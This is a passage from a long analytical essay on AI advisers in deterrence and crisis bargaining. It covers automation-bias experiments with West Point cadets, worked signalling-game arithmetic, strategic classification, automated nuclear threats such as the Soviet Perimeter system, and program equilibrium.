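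In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aeroplane against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Those are shares of all the rounds counted, including the ones in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

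Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this figure may overstate their distrust of the AI. The paper says it counts only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, yet its totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, almost exactly match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. If they included all of these, many of the "rejections" came from people who were already right and had nothing to change. The lower rate of following bad advice is the more reliable finding.

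Even that may not be due to military training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many of them had presumably seen chatbots make mistakes. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, but about equally often for AI and human advice.

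*AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that found evidence of automation bias when participants were put in a situation like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false. Like the aeroplane experiments, the thesis tested how people respond to advice they can see.

### Following, choosing and never seeing

An adviser can shape a leader's decision by recommending an option, drawing up the list of options, or filtering the information the leader sees. The aeroplane experiments measure the effect of recommendations. Each participant looked at the evidence, formed an opinion, and then received advice they could accept or refuse. A leader who chooses from a machine's list, or reads only what a machine has let through, may never find themselves disagreeing with it.

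In an American Air Force experiment called DASH 2, AI produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people working alone (Henley, 2025, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*). A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that not all the AI's attack plans would have worked. Nellis Air Force Base reported that in the next experiment, DASH 3, 97 per cent of the best AI system's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's options.

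Those results give commanders a good reason to use the machine's list, but they don't show how the list changes what a commander chooses. "Viable" is also a narrow test, because a landing on the island could be viable and still start a war. Suppose the rival's adviser lists a landing, a blockade and a missile test, in that order. A leader who distrusts AI might reject the landing, choose the blockade and believe the decision was independent, yet never have considered meeting the guardian's ambassador because the adviser didn't list it. An experiment on following advice would count this leader as having resisted the machine.

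The CSIS games can't show how a menu affects choices, because both groups chose from the same 24 options, all written by people. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to give different lists to groups that had the same facts, and let another group write its own. How the staff use the list would matter too. A technical expert in the IST exercise distinguished between treating an AI's output as an idea that still needs checking and treating it as the check itself. A staff that still checks the list might add the missing meeting, but one that treats the list as the check probably won't.

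Filtering is even harder to study. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, when someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues could test only errors of commission, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer, and all participants had seen the aeroplane.

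Suppose 5,000 reports about the guardian's forces reach the rival's capital in a day, and the AI passes on 50. It drops a report that the hospital ships are still in port, because ships that haven't moved don't look like news. But the guardian kept them there to show that there was still time to talk. A leader who overrules the AI nine times out of ten will miss that offer, and so will one who always obeys it. Training leaders to question the AI's recommendations wouldn't help, because it didn't make one here. An experiment could measure the effect by planting one such report and comparing leaders whose AI drops it with leaders whose AI passes it on.

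## A signalling game with a machine reader

An adviser that drops the report about the hospital ships has missed a signal. Another might report a signal that the guardian never sent. The harm from each error depends on what the rival's leader believed beforehand and how often guardians bluff, and a small game makes that harm easy to calculate. The game is only an illustration, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. No outsider knows the error rates of a real government's adviser.

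The model is a signalling game. In the general form that *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) sets out, a sender has private information, its "type", and takes an action that a receiver can observe. The receiver then updates its beliefs and acts. Here the sender is the guardian, whose type is either resolved or unresolved, and the receiver is the rival. The only change is that the rival's leader sees whether the AI adviser flagged the guardian's action, but not the action itself.

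### When a flag deters

If the rival lands on the island and the guardian yields, the rival gains 1. If the guardian fights, the rival loses 3. Staying at home is worth 0. When the leader thinks the guardian is resolved with probability p, landing is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p

so the rival lands whenever p is below 1/4. Suppose the leader starts at 0.2. Landing is then worth 0.2, and without further news the rival lands.

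A resolved guardian always sends a signal, say a carrier deployment. An unresolved guardian sends the same signal with probability m. This copying of the signs of resolve is called mimicry. The adviser flags the signal with probability d if the guardian sent it, and raises a false alarm with probability f if the guardian sent nothing.

The adviser therefore flags a resolved guardian with probability d and an unresolved one with probability md + (1 − m)f. Bayes' rule gives the leader's belief after a flag:

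p = 0.2d / (0.2d + 0.8[md + (1 − m)f])

The rival stays at home if this is at least 1/4, counting a tie as staying at home. Rearranging gives

d / [md + (1 − m)f] ≥ 4/3

The adviser must be at least a third more likely to flag a resolved guardian than an unresolved one. This required ratio is low because the leader was already close to staying at home. For a leader who initially put the probability that the guardian was resolved at 0.1, the ratio would have to be 3.

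### A sharp adviser and a dull one

Suppose that 100 of these crises involve 20 resolved guardians and 80 unresolved ones, and that nobody bluffs. A sharp adviser, with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, flags 18 of the resolved guardians and 8 of the unresolved ones. Since 18 of the 26 flags are correct, a flag raises the leader's belief to about 0.69. A dull adviser, with d = 0.4 and f = 0.3, flags 8 resolved guardians and 24 unresolved ones. Only 8 of its 32 flags are correct, so a flag raises the leader's belief to exactly 0.25, which is just enough to deter.

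When there is no flag, the leader becomes more confident that the guardian will yield, and the rival lands. If the guardian was resolved and the adviser missed its signal, the landing starts a war. The guardian has paid for the deployment and still has to fight, and the rival loses 3 in a war it would have avoided if it had known about the signal.

| | Belief after a flag | Belief without a flag | Wars per 100 crises | Landings the guardian doesn't resist |
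|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal and no adviser | – | 0.20 | 20 | 80 |
| Dull adviser, no bluffing | 0.25 | 0.18 | 12 | 56 |
| Sharp adviser, no bluffing | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2 | 72 |
| Sharp adviser, 60% of unresolved guardians bluff | 0.28 | 0.06 | 2 | 34 |
| Sharp adviser, 80% of unresolved guardians bluff | 0.23 | 0.09 | 20 | 80 |

The dull adviser does not improve the rival's payoff. Over 100 crises, the rival gains 56 from unresisted landings and loses 36 in 12 wars, for a net gain of 20, the same as it would get by landing every time. The guardian gains a good deal, though, because wars fall from 20 to 12. So a guardian can have more reason than the rival to want the rival's leader to listen to a dull adviser.

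A more accurate adviser helps the rival and the resolved guardian but hurts the unresolved guardian, because fewer false alarms protect it. *Deterrence games and the disruption of information*, by Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, finds that in a related game more accurate intelligence raises everyone's expected payoff. In that game, the deterring side gets a noisy signal of whether its opponent has secretly made a hostile move, such as starting to build a bomb. The opponent can respond to better intelligence by not making the move. An unresolved guardian has no similar option, because the adviser is trying to detect resolve, which the guardian lacks.

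An adviser can also cause wars that would not otherwise happen. Suppose the leader's initial belief that the guardian is resolved is 0.3 instead of 0.2. With no signal and no adviser, the rival always stays at home. If the dull adviser is added and raises no flag, the leader's belief should fall only to 0.27, so the rival should still stay at home. But a leader who mistakes the dull adviser for the sharp one will think the belief should fall to about 0.05, and will land. In 100 crises, 30 guardians will be resolved and the dull adviser will miss 60 per cent of them, so there will be 18 wars where there had been none. Automation bias matters most in cases like this, where the leader takes the absence of a warning as strong evidence.

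### Bluffing

With the sharp adviser, a flag deters the rival as long as the adviser flags no more than three unresolved guardians, whether bluffers or false alarms, for each resolved one. It flags 18 resolved guardians, so it can flag up to 54 unresolved ones and still deter. With no bluffing, it flags 8 unresolved guardians. More bluffing raises that number, which passes 54 when m is about 0.72. Beyond that point, the rival lands whether or not there is a flag, and wars rise from 2 to 20.

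Better software would hardly help. Even if the adviser never missed a deployment or raised a false alarm, deployments would stop deterring once m passed 0.75. The adviser would correctly report that the carriers had sailed, but sending them would no longer be good evidence of resolve.

The unresolved guardian chooses how often to bluff, however, and it will do so only if bluffing pays.

### How much the signal should cost

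Let deterrence be worth B_L to an unresolved guardian and B_H to a resolved one, with B_H the larger. Sending the signal raises the chance of a flag from f to d. If the rival stays at home after a flag and lands otherwise, the signal is worth (d − f)B_L to the unresolved guardian and (d − f)B_H to the resolved one. A signal costing c therefore separates them, meaning that only the resolved guardian sends it, when

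(d − f)B_L < c < (d − f)B_H

If B_L = 1 and B_H = 2, the cost that separates the two kinds of guardian depends on the adviser. With the sharp adviser, d − f is 0.8, so the cost must lie between 0.8 and 1.6. With the dull one, d − f is 0.1, so it must lie between 0.1 and 0.2. A deployment costing 1 therefore works if the adviser is sharp, but if it is dull, even a resolved guardian will not deploy. A gesture costing 0.15 works if the adviser is dull, but a bluffer will copy it if the adviser is sharp.

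The earlier fleet example shows the same thing. The fleet cost 30, and the island was worth 100 to a resolved guardian and 20 to an unresolved one. With the sharp adviser, the cost has to lie between 16 and 80, so the fleet still works as a signal. With the dull adviser, it has to lie between 2 and 10, so neither type of guardian sends the fleet. In practice a bigger fleet is also easier to detect, so spending more might raise d as well as c. But that only helps if the adviser is failing to detect the ships, not if it sees them all and classifies them as a routine exercise.

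A signalling cost in the right range makes separation possible but does not guarantee it. If the leader ignores flags, no guardian has a reason to send a costly signal. Every flag is then a false alarm, and the leader is right to ignore them. The guardian therefore has to believe that the leader listens to the adviser, which depends on the rival's internal politics as much as on its software.

The penalty for a dishonest signal can also come later. *How online misinformation works* (2025), which applies the biology of animal signals to lying, points out that punishment for faking a signal may be what keeps it honest. An audience cost is a punishment of this kind, because the guardian's leader incurs it only after backing down. Suppose the rival's leader relies on the adviser to judge whether a public pledge is serious. A bluffer facing the sharp adviser is caught only one time in ten, so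 the audience cost would have to be at least 8 times what deterrence is worth to the bluffer to make bluffing unprofitable. With the dull adviser, about 0.17 times would be enough. An adviser that reliably recognises pledges thus makes them safer to fake, because when it flags a pledge, the rival usually stays at home and the pledge goes untested.

In the equilibria that *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses, a weak defender imitates a strong one only by making a commitment so large that it, too, would fight if challenged, so there is no bluff to detect.

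Even words that do the speaker no direct harm can sometimes convey information. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat may cause a breach in relations that goes beyond the matter in dispute. A state unwilling to carry out a threat will keep quiet if it has more to lose from such a breach than it could gain, so making the threat is some evidence of resolve. A machine reader can draw this inference only if its data cover the two states' relationship beyond the dispute.

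The game also leaves out restraint, which the mobilisation that stops halfway was meant to show along with resolve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reverses Fearon's games, so that a state about to gain a decisive advantage tries to show that it would not abuse that advantage. A guardian that wants to show both resolve and restraint can mobilise too much, because each extra ship may raise the chance that the adviser flags resolve but lower the chance that it detects the offer to talk.

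### Tailoring the signal to the adviser

Now suppose the guardian learns that the sharp adviser gives nearly all its weight to tanker aircraft. Moving some tankers produces the same flag as sending the carriers, but lowers the guardian's payoff by 0.3 instead of 1.

In a single crisis, this may benefit the guardian. If the rival's leader still assumes that only resolved guardians set off the flag, the tankers will deter as well as the carriers did. But an unresolved guardian can also move tankers, and will accept a loss of up to 0.8 to do so.

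Once the leader expects bluffing, the game has a mixed equilibrium. Unresolved guardians copy the signal about 72 per cent of the time, which leaves the leader's belief after a flag at exactly 1/4 and makes the leader indifferent. The leader then stays at home after 0.3/0.8, or about 38 per cent, of flags, which is just enough for bluffing to break even. The adviser still flags 18 of the 20 resolved guardians, but the leader stays at home in only about 7 of those 20 crises. The other 13 end in war, compared with 2 when the signal was the more expensive carriers.

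Knowing the adviser's rule therefore helps honest senders and bluffers alike, and a signal tailored to the rule informs the leader only if faking it still requires a sacrifice. A guardian that knows the rule could still choose, from several expensive deployments, the one the adviser detects most reliably. It could also look for a signal that demands a greater sacrifice from a bluffer than from a guardian that means to fight, such as moving ammunition to the island from another border. A guardian that means to fight wants the ammunition there anyway, while a bluffer would be weakening the other border to move ammunition it doesn't plan to use.

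Written signals are a poor choice because AI makes them easier for everyone to produce. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models senders who can offer both polished material and hard evidence, including when a weak sender can produce polish using AI with less effort than a strong sender needs by hand. To separate the two, a signal must burden the weak sender at least as much as passing for strong would benefit it. If enough hard evidence is available, it can separate them without polish. A rival's language model might be very good at interpreting the guardian's diplomatic notes, but the guardian can use its own model to write any number of resolute-sounding notes.

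### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis made a similar distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder (2000) explains in *Robert Jervis* that Jervis separated signals, which an actor can send with little effort, from indices, which would take too many resources to fake or are too integral to the actor to be faked. Political scientists now usually call these cheap talk and costly signals, but Jervis's word "index" is useful here because it covers evidence that nobody meant to send. If the adviser has noticed that guardians that went on to fight had moved their tankers first, the tanker movements are an index. Once guardians know that the adviser looks for these movements, and can make them without giving up much, the movements become a signal in Jervis's sense and the rival learns much less from them.

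Jervis went further in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), where he asked how observers use a state's past behaviour. They might judge whether it keeps its word, which he called its "signalling reputation". Or they might ignore statements and anything else a state can easily manipulate, and look only at whether it had stood firm, compromised or retreated. If most observers did this, pledges would have little effect. A state could warn others of what it was going to do anyway, but could not make a threat believable by staking its reputation on it.

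An AI adviser built mainly on records of what states did would be an observer of this second kind. It would be hard to mislead with speeches, but for the same reason a guardian could not commit itself by pledging on television to defend the island, and so would lose one of its easier ways of avoiding a war.

Jervis also described how an inference can undermine itself once everybody knows about it. In 1975, soon after evacuating Indochina, the United States used force to free the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodia had seized, to show that it would still defend its other interests. Others might then learn to expect firmness after a retreat. But if they do, a retreat no longer makes a state look weak, and the state has no need to prove its firmness. He compared this to a poker player who has just been caught bluffing. The other players may call the next bet because they think he bluffs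 a lot, or fold because they think he wouldn't dare to bluff again.

*Rational Deterrence in an Imperfect World* (1991) addresses this problem by looking for inferences that remain correct when states know about them and act accordingly. In its simplest case, each state has a hidden cost of intervening between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Intervening brings a known benefit *x*, and the weight *a* measures how much the state cares about its reputation. States intervene if their cost is below *x* + *a*/2. With *x* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.5. States with costs between 0.3 and 0.5 intervene only to look tough, and observers know this. But the average cost is still 0.25 among states that intervene and 0.75 among those that don't, so observers are right to infer something about a state's cost from whether it intervenes. Publicity weakens the evidence in this case but doesn't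 destroy it, because intervening is still not worthwhile for the states with the highest costs.

### Designing a rule that bluffers cannot beat

Computer scientists have studied the problem from the reader's side under the name strategic classification. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here "resolved" and "unresolved". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to choose pupils, parents will buy many books that nobody reads.

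In this game, a "Jury" publishes a rule, and a "Contestant" then decides whether to give up some of its payoff to change what the Jury sees. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant as it was before any change. The Contestant's payoff is 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so it will give up anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

The solution is simple if each state of affairs has a price that doesn't depend on how the Contestant got there. The Jury should then judge Contestants only by that price, ignoring anything they can change for free, and set the threshold higher than it really wants by the amount they are willing to pay. Suppose the school wants homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 60 more to get a child in. The school should ask for 160, because a family that started with 100 will buy the 60 it needs, but one that started with 90 won't buy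 70.

A rival could build its adviser on this principle, so that it adds up what the guardian's visible actions cost and reports resolve only if the total is more than a bluffer would pay. This is the logic of sinking costs, which Hardt and colleagues reached from machine learning without discussing war. Their solution has the same drawback, because even those who aren't bluffing must spend extra to prove it. The family that already had 100 books must buy 60 more, and a resolved guardian must pay for ships it would not otherwise have sent.

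The adviser would need to know how much the guardian gives up by taking each action, though perhaps not exactly. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using only rough estimates of what spammers give up to game the filter. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. But a spam filter can learn from many labelled examples, while an adviser has only a few past crises, many of which historians still argue about.

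The price of sending a carrier does depend on the route, since it is much lower if the carrier is already in the region. Hardt and colleagues proved that when prices depend on the route, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a rule that no small change would improve probably can't be found efficiently in general. These are worst-case results, so a military might still find a decent rule for a particular rival.

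Keeping the rule secret helps only partly. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. People also try to manipulate rules they haven't seen. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of college applicants who retake tests or choose easier classes. Secrecy probably protects an AI adviser better than it protects an admissions office. Thousands of applicants can compare results every year, but a rival government rarely decides whether to invade an island, so there are few decisions from which to infer its adviser's rule.

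In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) distinguish gaming, which changes only what the classifier sees, from improvement, which also changes the underlying facts. They note that earlier research found no way to stop gaming by redesigning the classifier alone. Mobilisation can be both gaming and improvement, because Slantchev argued that even carriers sent for show make the guardian more willing to fight. A classifier in Huang, Alkarmi and Liu's model can also give no classification when its confidence is low. When a mobilisation has stopped halfway, "unclear" might be the most useful thing an adviser could report.

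### When the guardian's adviser cannot stay silent

So far the guardian has decided for itself what to reveal, but it may have an AI that helps it decide. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) examines when such help is good for a defender. The paper's original concern is chatbots that can't tell whether a question comes from a potential victim or a potential attacker. One theorem shows that, under certain limits on computing power, if public advice always lets the defender work out its best strategy, it also lets an equally capable attacker work out its own best strategy.

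A second set of results concerns an AI that has information neither side has, that both sides trust, and whose goal is to help the defender. In one game, a treasure lies in one of two places and each side searches one. If only one side finds the treasure, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2. With no advice, each side averages 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender averages 3/4. If it tells both, each averages 1/2 again.

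Public advice can still help if the AI chooses what to reveal. Another game has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If the AI always announces the situation, the defender averages 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it announces the situation only when that helps the defender, and gives the same uninformative message in the other two, the defender averages 3/4.

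In both of those games, one side's gain is the other's loss. Deterrence is different because both sides would usually prefer to avoid a war. Mattsson and colleagues found that in games that mix conflict with shared interests, an informed, well-meaning AI can leave the defender worse off.

In their first example, the AI advises the defender privately. The defender can guess which of two situations it is in or decline to guess, and it loses 10 if it guesses wrong. Without the AI, it declines, and the attacker's best response leaves it with a payoff of 3. With the AI, the defender will guess correctly. The attacker never hears the advice, but knowing that the defender has a good adviser is enough to make it switch to a different move, which leaves the defender with only 2. A government that advertises its AI to deter rivals should consider how they will adapt to it.

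Their second example is closer to the island. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can launch a major attack, a minor attack or none. If the attacker can't tell whether the defender is strong, its best choice is a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. Suppose the defender then gets an AI that can identify its true strength and prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. When the defender is weak, the AI discloses nothing. The attacker infers weakness from the lack of proof and launches a major attack, which gives the defender −10. With the AI, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

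An AI that could commit in advance to always staying silent would avoid the defender's loss in both examples. Without such a commitment, a promise of silence isn't credible, because the AI has a reason to break it whenever the defender is strong. The results show that such games exist but don't show that they are common, and the size of the loss comes from the −10. Still, a proof of strength is the ideal costly signal, since a weak defender can't fake it. The more reliable such proofs become, the more a rival can infer from silence.

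## Automated threats and bargaining between readable programs

Mattsson and colleagues' weak defender lost because it had no way to commit its AI to staying silent. A state that can bind its AI can also use it to commit itself to a threat, whether or not the AI also interprets signals. A president who threatens nuclear war over an island may have second thoughts, and the rival knows it. If a computer will fire when the first troops land, those second thoughts make no difference. Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of commitment in the 1950s, with human agents in mind.

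### Agents who cannot bend

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's limit, so his refusal to pay it isn't believable. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather not buy. A seller who can see the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

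Sending an agent can achieve the same thing. If the agent can pay no more than $16,000 and nobody can change the instructions before the deadline, the seller gains nothing by arguing. But the seller must be able to see that the instructions are fixed, or the buyer gives up flexibility without gaining any leverage. Schelling also noticed that the seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. A machine has a similar weakness if a general or an engineer can switch it off, because the rival can then put pressure on whoever gives that person orders.

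Threatening certain war is often more than a state needs or dares to do. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), also by Schelling, describes "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state makes this kind of threat by creating a situation in which war may break out whether or not anyone chooses it, through accident, panic, faulty machinery or a process that nobody fully understands. In one of his examples, a driver responds to an armed hitchhiker by pressing the accelerator to the floor. The driver doesn't want to die, but the speed puts both of their lives at risk until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window.

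In the signalling game, the rival was deterred if it put the chance of war at 1/4 or more. That threshold is the same whether the danger comes from a resolved leader or from a machine.

The machine may also fire when nobody has landed. Suppose the guardian gains 1 by keeping the rival away and loses 9 in a war. If the chance of an accident is *q*, switching the machine on is worth 1 − 10*q*, so the guardian should leave it off if *q* is above 1/10. A machine that is certain to fire after a landing, but has a 12 per cent chance of firing by accident, is therefore not worth having. Schelling assumes that the risk of an accident is proportional to the threatened risk. If so, a machine with a 25 per cent chance of firing after a landing has only a 3 per cent chance of an accident. It still deters and is worth 0.7 to the guardian. The best automated threat in this model is the weakest one that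 deters.

### What the Dead Hand automated

The Soviet Dead Hand, officially called Perimeter, went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that once someone had activated the system, it monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a working link to the leadership.

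According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, if the link worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system shut down on the assumption that someone who could order a counterattack was still alive. If the link was dead, the system transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer, still had to decide whether to launch.

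Perimeter automated the detection of an attack, the conclusion that the leaders were dead, and the transfer of their authority, but left the launch to a duty officer. An American planner judging whether the Soviet Union would retaliate still had to guess what that officer would do.

Two men who worked on Perimeter said it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, according to a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who sees a doubtful warning of attack may launch at once for fear of losing the chance. If retaliation is guaranteed, the leader can wait to see whether the warning was false. This use of automation would work even if the enemy had never heard of it, unlike a machine meant to frighten an enemy, which the enemy has to know about.

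### An invasion of Estonia

Perimeter was defensive, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could use an automated threat to protect a conquest. In their experiment, they asked British respondents to imagine that it is 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In this scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

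In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, he has announced that Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

The first study stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The other two did not, because a real system might well include an override. Members of the public each saw one version, chosen at random. Each Member of Parliament (MP) saw both versions in random order, which provides more information from a small sample.

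| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO struck | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39 per cent in both) |
| Support for striking anyway | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
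| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about an automated threat strongly opposed a strike, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about an ordinary threat. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported striking. Automation did not make respondents significantly more afraid of Russia, more willing to spend on defence or more supportive of Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is partly because any nuclear threat pushed those answers close to their limits.

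The MPs are the respondents closest to real decisions, and their answers fit the theory least well. If automation works by preventing the leader from backing down, it should make a nuclear attack seem more likely to the target. The MPs thought an attack was equally likely whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were less willing to strike when the threat was automated.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge. This explanation works only if the MPs also disliked not knowing the odds, because someone who simply weighs gains against losses should treat an uncertain estimate of 39 per cent the same as a confident one. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that the MPs may have thought voters would more easily accept their backing down if they could point to an unprecedented machine. In that case, automation could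 help a coercer even if nobody thought it made an attack more likely.

In the scenario, Putin also avoids the hardest part, proving that the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that it is enough for a target to think the system might be on, and that a state could make that more believable with tests, public statements or private messages. But doubt would probably weaken the effect. If the first study's respondents had thought the claim had only a 50% chance of being true, and their estimates had moved in proportion, the 12.3-point gain would have shrunk to about 6 points.

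The target of an automated threat can also try to fool the sensors instead of backing down. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that AI systems have historically been hard to protect against manipulated input data. It also cites section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. That law would make it harder to believe an American claim to have built a system that carries out nuclear threats automatically.

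### Automating the signal instead of the war

A state could instead automate how it shows resolve and leave the decision to fight with its leaders. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Hiroto Sawada and colleagues propose that a state choose its signalling rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule fixes which costly act the state will carry out if it turns out to be resolved, and which it will carry out if it turns out not to be. Once the dispute arrives, the state has to follow the rule when it signals, but it can still choose whether to fight or back down.

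This reduces how much a signal has to cost. In the fleet example, the island was worth 20 to an unresolved guardian. If a convincing signal were sure to keep the rival away, it would have to cost at least 20 to discourage bluffing. But if the rule allows a signal only when the guardian is resolved, and nobody can break the rule, there is no bluffing to discourage. The signal only has to look different from doing nothing, so a single patrol boat costing 1 would be enough.

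The guardian can save more by choosing which type sends the boat. Suppose 20 guardians in 100 are resolved. If they send boats, the total cost is 20, compared with at least 400 for signals that work without a rule. If 80 are resolved, the total cost is lower when the 20 unresolved guardians send boats instead. A boat then means that the guardian will not fight, and no boat means that it will. Sawada and colleagues call this the "reversal of meaning". A rival's AI adviser that had learned from past crises, in which ships usually meant resolve, would read both signals backwards unless someone gave it the rule.

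A state guarding a prize agrees in advance to announce its own weakness because it doesn't yet know whether it will be weak, and because the announcements make its silence more convincing when it is strong. In the model, rivals differ in how much they want the prize, so a firmer belief in the guardian's resolve deters more of them. The result requires that the guardian do better on average when rivals know for certain whether it is strong or weak than when they are in doubt. Sawada and colleagues show that this condition holds for several common distributions if rivals want the prize badly enough relative to what they would lose in a war.

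A large audience cost is still better for the guardian than any of these signals, because the leader incurs it only after being challenged and backing down, but it has to be very large. Suppose 80 per cent of rivals would stay away from a guardian they thought was resolved. A bluff is then worth 16 to an unresolved guardian, so a fleet costing 16 is enough to discourage it. A bluffer who makes a pledge incurs the audience cost only when a rival calls the bluff, which happens one time in five, so the audience cost would have to be 80 to discourage bluffing.

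A somewhat smaller audience cost may still commit an unresolved guardian to fight. That deters as many rivals as real resolve would, but it also causes more wars, because guardians that would have given up the island now fight the rivals who come anyway. If audience costs of that size aren't available either, unresolved guardians bluff, and rivals test threats that sometimes turn out to be real. (The earlier finding that weak defenders don't bluff holds only when large audience costs are available.) In this last case, the signalling rule leaves the guardian better off and leads to fewer wars. Sawada and colleagues think this case may be the realistic one, since there is little evidence for very large audience costs. Compared with ordinary costly signals, however, their rule only saves money and doesn't reduce the chance of war.

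They suggest making such a rule binding either by law or through an algorithm that assesses the state's resolve, selects the act and carries it out. The American DEFCON system already links levels of threat to specific military preparations, and during the Cuban missile crisis Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pointed out that the Soviet Union would notice at once if the level of alert fell. The algorithm might issue warnings that set off expensive preparations, or use up ammunition without hurting anyone.

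The algorithm would have to estimate how resolved the government is. If ministers provide the information, they can falsify it. If the estimate relies on public facts such as treaties, trade and opinion polls, the rival can use the same facts and learns little from the boat. The algorithm would need secret information that the government could not tamper with, but the government is usually the source of such information.

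An unresolved guardian would have a strong reason to cheat, since it would lose 1 by faking a signal and could gain 20. Under a reversed rule, it could cheat just by keeping the boat in port. Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment to later research, but the island game gives a rough idea of how much cheating the ordinary rule could withstand. In that game, signals stopped deterring once more than three-quarters of unresolved guardians bluffed, even with a perfect adviser. For the rule to deter, then, the rival needs some reason to think that at least a quarter of unresolved governments can't break it.

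### Programs that read each other

Suppose both sides hand their bargaining to programs that can read each other's code. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace this idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, formalized it.

His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who changed gets no more than the payoff from mutual defection, so neither has a reason to change. This holds even though the game is played only once and there is no court or reputation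 to enforce cooperation.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players could reach, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

For example, suppose two states, the guardian and the rival, both claim fishing waters worth 10 in total. Each can make a hard demand or a soft one. Payoffs are listed with the guardian's first.

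| | Rival soft | Rival hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Guardian soft** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Guardian hard** | 7, 3 | −10, −10 |

Both sides could submit the same program, one that plays soft against an identical program and hard against anything else. Each side would then get 5. This equal split is stable because a side that switched to another program would face a hard demand and get 3 at most.

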